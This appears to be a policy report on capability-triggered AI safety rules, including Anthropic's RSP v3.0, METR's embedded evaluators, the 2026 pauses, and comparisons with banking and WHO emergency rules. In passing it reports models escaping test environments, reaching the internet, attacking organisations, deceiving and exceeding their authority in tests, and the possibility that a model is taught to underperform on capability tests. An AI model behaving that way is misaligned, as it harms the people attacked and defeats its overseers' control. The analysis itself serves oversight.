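However, the restriction might force a developer to keep using a measure that turns out not to work. The clause could allow a replacement if the developer shows that it achieves the intended result at least as well. The developer can show this only if the rule states the intended result, which is a good reason to include it alongside the measure.

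Reviews also have to be frequent, because a capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold between annual ones.

### Preparing before the trigger

Some safeguards take so long to build that the obligation to start must apply before the capability exists. Karnofsky suggests that a developer predict when a capability will arrive and work backwards from that date to decide how many people it needs. Painter has seen such policies lead companies to put more staff and resources into security and safety. Managers may treat this work as secondary to products until they realise that missing safeguards could delay the next model.

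OpenAI's experience shows how building safeguards late can disrupt work. In August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until it could move them to more secure environments. It prioritized moving safety and alignment research. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

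Suppose the slowest safeguard takes eight months to build and capability doubles every four months. The developer must then start by the time its models reach a quarter of the trigger level. A rule could set preparation duties like these:

| Point reached | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Training exceeds a compute threshold | Publish draft safeguards and estimate how long each will take to build |
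| A quarter of the trigger level | Start building the safeguards that take eight months |
| Half the trigger level | Let a red team attack the finished parts, and draft a safety case |
| The trigger | Have every safeguard working and the safety case accepted, or stop |

Preparation costs money even if the capability never arrives, and heavy advance spending would turn optimists against the rule. Early duties should therefore focus on inexpensive plans and on safeguards that help against many dangers. Karnofsky's example is security for model weights, which could also protect against risks nobody has thought of yet. Filters for one kind of request can wait longer, especially if a developer can add them quickly.

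### How a safeguard ends

Better defences in society can make a safeguard unnecessary even if the model stays as capable. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 to 10 percent. Better screening of DNA orders then stops 95 percent of the novices who would have succeeded, so the figures fall to 0.05 and 0.5 percent. The model still makes success ten times as likely, but it now adds 0.45 percentage points instead of 9. The safeguard might end under an exit clause based on the percentage points added, but it would stay indefinitely under one based on the relative increase.

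The same evidence may justify ending one safeguard but not another. If attackers find a supplier that doesn't screen orders, a developer can restore its filters within days but can't recover weights it has published. The rule should therefore require stronger and longer-lasting evidence for publishing weights than for removing filters.

Better safety methods could also justify relaxing a limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed that AI developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how reliably people can monitor a model. Separate limits on how far AI may surpass people could change as confidence in safety methods grows. OpenAI accepts that interpreting such standards will require judgement, so an exit clause should also specify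 who decides whether that confidence is justified.

An escape clause, by contrast, lets a developer continue while the danger remains. METR's suggested version covered developers whose competitors press ahead, and Painter adds that stopping might then increase the risk. He thinks companies still need to settle what they would owe the public and the government in that situation. They might have to explain why the risk is so high, demonstrate the dangerous capability to officials, and ask the state to intervene. A competitor's recklessness doesn't justify making theft easier, so the developer should keep any safeguards it can still provide, such as protection for the weights.

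## Who declares a crossing, and what AI companies have done

Safeguards cannot begin until somebody declares that a model has reached the trigger. Under company policies, the developer makes that declaration, even though it pays for the safeguards and loses sales if they delay a product. An outsider has a smaller financial stake in the decision but usually doesn't know the model as well.

### Four possible declaring bodies

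| Declaring body | Knowledge of the model | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees training data, unreleased models and internal incidents | Weak, because it bears the cost | Days, if it wants to act |
| Auditor | Depends on what the developer shares | Partial, because the developer usually chooses it | Weeks to months |
| Government institute | Good on tests it runs itself, weaker on what happens inside the company | No stake in the developer's profits, but open to political pressure | Weeks to months |
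| Court | Depends on evidence from the parties, but can order them to produce it | Strong | Months to years |

These are rough judgements. A developer has the best access to its own systems, for example, but can still overlook their faults. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise from March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that two outsiders had found other vulnerabilities at OpenAI, also in three weeks.

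Even auditors that charge nothing depend on developers. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An auditor that announces an unwelcome crossing could therefore lose its access. Deep access also makes an auditor a target for thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

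A government institute doesn't need the developer's goodwill if the law gives it access. But its officials may want their own country's companies to lead, or may fear blame for a false alarm. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to giving officials a "kill switch" over AI when nobody has explained how to control the officials.

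Courts are too slow to declare a crossing, since a developer could have far more capable models by the end of a year-long lawsuit. Courts are more useful afterwards, when they can make witnesses testify about whether a developer hid a crossing.

A rule can combine these bodies. It could require the developer to report a worrying result within days and start the safeguards provisionally. A government institute, helped by auditors, could then confirm the crossing or lift the safeguards, and a court could hear appeals while the safeguards stayed in place. The institute's power to declare a crossing over the developer's objection is especially important, because without it the developer could block the rule by saying nothing.

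### What a developer gains by declaring

Suppose the safeguards would cost a developer 10 units, including lost sales. If outsiders discovered that it had concealed a crossing, it would lose 40 units through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, concealment has an expected cost of 4 units, so the developer can expect to save 6 by staying silent. It gains from declaring only if the chance of discovery is above 25 percent.

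More generally, let *s* be the cost of the safeguards, *q* the chance of discovery and *f* the penalty. A developer that considers only its own costs will declare a crossing if *s* < *qf*. With a penalty of 40 units, it will declare a crossing that requires a 1-unit safeguard if the chance of discovery is above 2.5 percent, but it won't declare one that requires a 50-unit halt even if discovery is certain.

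Evaluators inside the company can raise *q*, and the law can raise *f*. A regulator can also lower *s* by requiring less, though this may protect people less. Part of *s* is the lead a developer loses to its competitors, so *s* also falls if the same rule binds those competitors too.

A developer can conceal a crossing without lying, by postponing a difficult test or interpreting an ambiguous result in its own favour. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it did either on purpose. But the formula leaves out some reasons to declare a crossing. Employees may care about the danger, and announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is.

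If the safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the capability is absent, the developer no longer saves anything by staying silent. Suppose a thorough test costs 1 unit and has a 30 percent chance of clearing the model. Running it saves the developer an expected 3 units on safeguards, for a net gain of 2.

Shifting the burden doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because a developer could still save 10 units with a misleading test. But the developer would have to make a specific claim and supply evidence that others can check, so it is more likely to be caught than one that avoided looking.

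### Four announced crossings

Anthropic and OpenAI have often applied safeguards before anyone proved that a model had reached the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the level of protection in its policy for models that could substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but not that the model had reached the threshold. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

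Anthropic responded with classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with such weapons. It also limited how quickly data could leave its network, to make the weights harder to steal. Declared safeguards can still fail. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

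OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It reached a firmer conclusion about GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, after the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in well-defended software.

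| Model and date | Evidence | What switched on | What the developer still released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the threshold | Classifiers for weapons requests and stronger security for the weights | The model, to the public |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of High capability | Training to refuse, monitoring and account bans | The agent, to paying subscribers |
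| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No definitive evidence of High capability | Monitoring, and vetting for sensitive security work | The model, to paying subscribers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Successful attacks in expert-led tests | Tighter internal controls, and full cyber abilities only for a small group of testers | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests |

The developer made the decision in all four cases, and none of the decisions kept the model off the market. The formula would roughly predict this, since each company could add safeguards and still sell its product. Astra was the most disruptive case, because OpenAI had to pause internal work. But the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so outsiders were already examining its models and would have been more likely to discover a concealed crossing.

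These cases show that developers sometimes act on uncertain evidence. Nobody knows how often developers stay silent about a crossing, because unannounced crossings can't be counted.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising a halt, which is the most expensive safeguard. It had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain how the company replaced that policy on 24 February.

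The promise had always included an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, broader version applied if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have acknowledged the danger and urged the US government to regulate.

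| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause training and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Start from a high standard and lower it if competitors don't match it | Start from a lower standard and raise it if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |
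| AI research | Make a case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Pursue published safety goals once a model can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some unreleased models |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that proved more effective, if the cost was comparable.

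Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Anthropic's other reason was that the old triggers discouraged honesty. Declaring a crossing could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare one. This is the case in the formula where *s* is 50 and *f* is 40. The penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is mostly damage to a company's reputation, which may well cost it less than a long halt.

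But lowering *s* solves only part of the problem. A developer can easily be honest about a crossing that places no burden on the developer itself, but then the declaration protects people only if someone else acts on it. Anthropic was in effect relying on governments and competitors to respond to its reports.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, led the work on version 3.0. In his view, the earlier policy worked well when it set an ambitious but achievable target. To make Claude resist jailbreaks about weapons, for example, Anthropic needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. The policy gave them a common goal, and he doubts the company would have achieved as much without something like it.

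The next targets would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

He also thinks he was wrong to imagine a single line at which the danger would be clear. In the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. He expects that a company that paused alone under such uncertainty would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He accepts that a pause by one company could sometimes be right, but has very little confidence that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

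Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and his 2024 paper allowed for escape clauses. The new policy is still a considerable retreat from that paper's central idea. His argument about the grey zone is persuasive because the evidence on biological weapons remained ambiguous. But a rule can prepare for ambiguity by requiring temporary safeguards until better tests are ready, so his argument is stronger against an unlimited halt than against any halt at all.

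### What the critics said

Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy rather negatively but came to see it more favourably. They worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators, whereas they expect less reaction if Anthropic admits in a Risk Report that the danger is high and justifies deployment anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

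They point out that the new system still relies largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. The system requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. They suggest modest promises that Anthropic could have kept regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

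On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. If the company had left the promise in place and then relied on the exception to it, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was better to announce the change openly than to break the promise later, but he thinks Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. Its employees had used the policy to answer critics. In an earlier discussion, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had called the conditions for a pause "very clear" and complained that a critic must not have read them. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

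Zvi also disputes that the exception had already made the promise conditional in the same way. The exception applied when a competitor had passed or was about to pass a threshold and Anthropic would add little to the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic can reach a dangerous threshold first. Zvi concludes that Anthropic's remaining commitments are better described as intentions.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, prefers the new version of the policy but admits that he and others had spoken as if the old promises were much firmer than they proved to be. Painter, of METR, liked its emphasis on public reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single event sets off an alarm.

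These criticisms are especially serious for people who wanted an immediate halt and accepted triggered rules as a compromise. The compromise gives them very little if the company can withdraw its promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

### METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

If a company no longer promises to stop, outsiders need to know how dangerous its models are. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. According to Reuters, the METR employees cannot see customer data, legally protected information or the design of the models.

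Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information. These terms are much better than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers would not normally learn of a review that a company had blocked.

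Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that a team this small will spend most of its time trying to keep up with documents. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

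METR's separate investigation of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving shows that outsiders can learn a lot, although a company can still hide a lot from them. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that after 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR attributed about 80 percent of the roughly twofold speed-up to AI. Eleven weeks is a long time for such an investigation, because capability that doubles every four months grows by about 55 percent in that period.

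Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His reason is plausible, but it also serves the company's commercial interests. An official with legal access could check the redacted evidence without publishing it.

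METR also has no authority to declare a crossing. It can make concealing one riskier for Anthropic, but the company still decides whether a model has met its threshold.

### A declaration based on future models

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic stated that its models had not reached its threshold for AI research. Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company's public mission in view, could have requested an outside review but had not. On 5 November, METR published its finding about the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that the AI research threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

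Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". According to a document published the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the declaration is about the company's research as a whole.

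This declaration came before any released model had clearly reached the threshold, which is the purpose of a rule with a buffer. It also fits Anthropic's claim that triggers encourage honesty when they demand less of a company. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold required the company to pursue its published safety goals but did not require it to stop.

However, concealment had also become riskier. Discovery was more likely because METR had just published strong evidence of acceleration, and the penalty was larger because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. These risks may explain the declaration as much as cheaper safeguards do. One case isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

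### What caused the pauses of 2026

Several pauses followed within months of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise. Most of them responded to something that had gone wrong.

| Pause | Immediate cause | Did a written capability threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops Astra work that lacks stronger controls, August | It cannot rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | Largely |
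| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest run, August | Its response to the Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra | Partly |
| Anthropic suspends outside cyber tests, summer | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | No |
| OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, September | A model in training had reached the internet | No |
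| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Tests found more deception and actions beyond its authority | No |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks, November | It wants better security and alignment | No |

OpenAI's first August pause is the best evidence that a written trigger can stop work. The company's framework required safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and OpenAI paused when it could not rule out that level. But the pause came less than three weeks after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Without the attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate Astra or interpreted the results more favourably.

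Incidents have some advantages as triggers. Once a model has broken out of a test, nobody has to argue about whether it could, and the developer can see which protection failed. After its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the test environment as the only barrier, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It added controls before it allowed outside cyber tests again. But incidents come far too late to be useful triggers for dangers such as biological weapons.

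OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of worrying results in tests that measured how the model behaved rather than what it could do. A rule with only capability thresholds might have allowed the release if the safeguards for Astra's known abilities were in place. A drafter could therefore add a condition about behaviour, such as a limit on how often a model exceeds its authority in tests.

A company can also stop without having promised to and without an accident. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first phase of training for its next model would begin in January instead of November. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

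At the same time, Anthropic had adopted a new triggered rule. A newly trained model that advances the frontier is not allowed to help with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. This condition is much easier to check than a biological threshold, but Anthropic still decides whether a model advances the frontier. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend.

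When Anthropic changed its policy, Zvi promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, six weeks corresponds to a gain of about 27 percent. The delay is a real sacrifice, but it is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought the old promise might require. Anthropic also decides when the delay ends, and outsiders cannot check that decision without published conditions for resuming.

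## How triggered rules have worked in banking and public health

Bank supervisors and health officials have used triggered rules for decades. US law obliges supervisors to act when a bank's financial ratios fall below set levels. An international banking standard gives national authorities a formula but lets them override it. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses broad criteria and its own judgement to declare emergencies. Under each system, the response to at least one crisis came late or not at all.

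### Prompt corrective action in US banks

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and 1990s, critics blamed US supervisors for acting too slowly against failing lenders. In 1991, Congress passed a rule called prompt corrective action. Under Title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Banks and Banking*, the rule's purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the fund that insures deposits.

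The trigger is a bank's capital, which is roughly what its owners would have left if it paid all its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund. Supervisors compare both total capital and tier 1 capital, a more dependable part of the total, with the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. They also calculate the leverage ratio, which is tier 1 capital divided by assets without any adjustment for risk.

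| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital (2008; now) | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6%; 8% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4%; 6% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits that come through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4%; 6% | Below 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days |
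| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3%; 4% | Below 3% | The supervisor must take stronger action, such as ordering a sale of shares or dismissing directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Same | Same | The supervisor must put the bank into receivership within 90 days or justify another action |

A bank becomes undercapitalised if it falls below the required level on any one of the ratios. The current levels come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), a regulation from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The regulation also added a fourth ratio, for the most dependable kind of tier 1 capital.

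The declaration is almost automatic because a bank counts as notified of its category on the day its quarterly financial report is due. No official has to decide whether to announce that the bank has crossed a threshold. Supervisors who find unsafe practices can also treat a bank as if it were one category lower, but they can't use this power to put it in the lowest category. A supervisor that keeps a critically undercapitalised bank open must get the deposit insurer's agreement and justify the decision again every 90 days.

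### How the rule performed after 2008

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks. Another 46 had closed or merged at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. A further 25 banks failed without triggering the rule.

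All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that never triggered the rule. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The rule may have helped in ways this comparison cannot show. The 25 banks were typically larger and may have had more capital, and no US bank operated without the rule. Officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds, which may have prevented failures that GAO could not count. They also said the 90-day deadline gave buyers time to examine a failing bank and led to higher bids. But the rule clearly failed in its main aim of preventing widespread losses. More than 300 banks failed from 2007 to 2010, at an estimated cost to the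 fund of almost $60 billion.

Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. If a bank takes 45 days to submit its plan and the supervisor takes 60 days to review it, more than half of those two quarters has passed before the supervisor approves the plan. Of the failed banks that triggered the rule, 40 percent skipped its first level and entered at one of the two worst levels.

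The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors had applied the rule appropriately, but that its effect was limited because it relied on capital and the downturn was sudden (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

### Why capital is a late signal

When borrowers stop repaying their loans, some of the loss may not yet appear in the bank's capital, so by the time capital falls below the threshold, it may be too late to save the bank. GAO therefore tested whether other figures would have given an earlier warning. In its model, an increase of one standard deviation in unpaid loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent. For the banks that later failed without triggering the rule, the estimated chance of failure in early 2008 averaged about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

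A rule that required intervention at banks with an estimated 20 percent chance of failure would cause many false alarms. If one in five of those banks fails, four in five interventions are unnecessary. Intervening would still be worthwhile if a missed failure cost more than four times as much as a needless intervention.

Supervisors already had early warnings of their own. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list in their last two years, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But the list did not require supervisors to act, and the signal that did came late. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no other enforcement action until their last 180 days.

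Bank regulators have been slow to add triggers other than capital ratios. In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* recommended tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices. Regulators raised some of the capital ratios in 2013 and considered other triggers, but had added none by June 2015, according to GAO.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $22.5 billion to the Deposit Insurance Fund. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO, but Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth was a sign of trouble. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the bank's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at similar banks. Supervisors had identified problems at the two banks as early as 2018 but didn't escalate their response in time. GAO asked Congress to consider triggers based on something other than capital,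 but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

So rule-makers found it much easier to raise an existing threshold than to replace a measure they knew lagged. An AI law with a poor trigger could get stuck in the same way, so it would help if the original law gave the regulator power to add new measures.

### Basel's countercyclical buffer

Prompt corrective action deals with one bank at a time, but risk can also build up across a whole country when lending grows too quickly. Under the countercyclical capital buffer, banks hold extra capital during a lending boom and can use it when they make losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out a formula for deciding how much extra capital banks should hold.

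An authority first divides all credit to households and non-financial companies by the country's GDP. It then subtracts the ratio's long-term trend, which it calculates with a statistical filter that gives more weight to recent data. If the resulting gap is *G* percentage points, the suggested add-on, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, is:

- 0 if *G* is 2 or less
- 2.5 × (*G* − 2) ÷ 8 if *G* is between 2 and 10
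- 2.5 if *G* is 10 or more

A gap of 6 points therefore gives an add-on of 1.25 percent.

The Committee set the lower threshold so that the gap would pass it at least two to three years before a crisis, because banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the add-on. The threshold also had to be high enough that no add-on would apply in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the add-on to reach its maximum before a major crisis.

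In the UK, the gap passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004 and reached 10 points two years later. The Committee dates the start of the country's banking crisis to 2007, so with 12 months' notice, the full add-on would have taken effect just as the crisis began.

The Committee lists 24 banking crises, and the average gap was above 2 points in the year before 19 of them. This is a good record, although the Committee chose the thresholds partly by looking at the same crises. The formula missed Germany's 2007 crisis, when the gap averaged −11 points, because that crisis came from exposures abroad. It would also have required extra capital in Germany in the late 1990s, though no full crisis followed.

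A past boom can also make the formula less sensitive, because it raises the trend. In early 2007, UK credit was 143.6 percent of GDP, which was 10.3 points above trend and enough for the maximum add-on. By mid-2009, the trend had risen to 149.7 percent. The same level of credit would then have been 6.1 points below trend and required no add-on. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator but accepts that many criticisms of it have merit.

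Partly for these reasons, the Committee does not make the formula binding. National authorities set the add-on, and they can go higher or lower than the formula if they explain why. That lets them correct the formula's mistakes, but also put off an unpopular decision.

When Covid-19 spread in March 2020, many countries had no buffer to release. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero. The UK cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero, and a planned increase to 2 percent would not have taken effect until December. No credit formula could have predicted a pandemic, so several authorities concluded that banks should hold some of the buffer even when nothing seems wrong. The UK now aims for about 2 percent in normal times, and the Basel Committee supported this approach as a voluntary option in 2022.

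If the buffer is positive in normal times, the authorities no longer depend entirely on an early warning. The equivalent for AI would be to require some basic safeguards, such as good security for model weights, before any test gives a worrying result.

### The World Health Organization's emergency declaration

WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The criteria set no threshold for the number of cases or their rate of growth. A committee of experts gives advice, but an emergency begins only when WHO's director-general declares one. Under a sanctions snapback, by contrast, penalties return unless countries agree to stop them.

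Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) reports that WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold. By May 2015, the disease had infected more than 26,000 people and killed more than 11,000. An independent panel could not explain why warnings between May and July 2014 had not produced an adequate response.

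The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) criticised "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring an emergency. Frontline's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed "Organizational Failings" at WHO* quotes the panel as saying that WHO seems to have hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told the programme that he and his colleagues had thought of Ebola as a severe disease that typically behaved in a certain way and could be handled. The critics therefore mainly fault WHO's judgement rather than a lack of data or powers. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argues that WHO failed to use authority it already had.

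Many countries had also not built the outbreak surveillance systems that the regulations require. Declaring an emergency can hurt the countries it is meant to help. Nearly a quarter of WHO's members broke the regulations with travel bans and other measures that interfered with the response, according to CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws*. An affected country may therefore not want WHO to declare an emergency, much as an AI developer may prefer not to announce that its model has crossed a capability threshold if that would delay its product.

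Officials who can only choose between no alert and the highest alert have a reason to wait for more certainty. The panel recommended an intermediate alert that WHO could issue earlier, and WHO (2015) planned for member countries to discuss the proposal in August.

In June 2024, WHO member countries adopted a different reform, agreeing to add a "pandemic emergency" to the International Health Regulations. The change took effect in September 2025. WHO had declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the regulations. To qualify as a pandemic emergency, an infectious disease must have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely, overwhelming health systems, and causing substantial social and economic disruption.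 It must also require a stronger international response.

This new level is above the existing declaration, whereas the Ebola panel wanted one below it. It may persuade governments to take the worst outbreaks more seriously, but it doesn't make the first warning come any sooner.

### Limits of the comparison

Banking and public health had repeated events to learn from. GAO could compare 295 banks that failed over a period of less than five years with banks that survived. There is no similar set of AI catastrophes to show which test scores come before a disaster, and AI rules are meant to prevent the events that would provide one. Experience can also mislead, as it did when WHO officials expected Ebola to follow its usual pattern.

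Banks also calculate their capital from common definitions every quarter, and government examiners check the results. AI testers have no measure as widely accepted, and even METR's time horizons depend on its choice of tasks.

A bank that raises more capital to satisfy the rule becomes safer, because it can absorb larger losses. But a developer whose model scores lower on a test of dangerous knowledge may have made the model safer, or may only have taught it to do badly on the test.

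The harm from acting late is also easier to repair in banking than in AI. The insurance fund can repay depositors after a bank fails, but money can't bring back people killed by a weapon, and a developer can't recall a model's weights once they are published. A delay that is tolerable with a small bank could therefore be far too long with AI.

Capability triggers have one advantage over bank capital triggers, because testers may find a dangerous capability before anyone uses it to cause harm, whereas capital falls only after a bank has made bad loans. A rule would lose much of that advantage if it waited for conclusive proof, or if its early warnings, like the supervisors' watch lists, did not require anyone to act.

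## Capability triggers in laws and bills

Most laws on advanced AI impose duties on developers above a certain size, measured in compute, revenue or spending, and few impose them because a model has gained a dangerous capability. The size-based laws require developers to write a safety framework, and the developers choose the capability thresholds in it. Several US bills would let the government halt a model, but the main ones allow this only when a catastrophe is close or an incident has already happened, which may be long after the model crosses a capability threshold.

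### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act formally uses a capability as its trigger. A developer has extra duties if its general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. But the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the trigger depends on how a model compares with its competitors rather than on any particular danger. The leading models would qualify even if they were all harmless, and a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon might no longer qualify once the leading models became much more capable.

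A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not specify which safeguards each test result requires.

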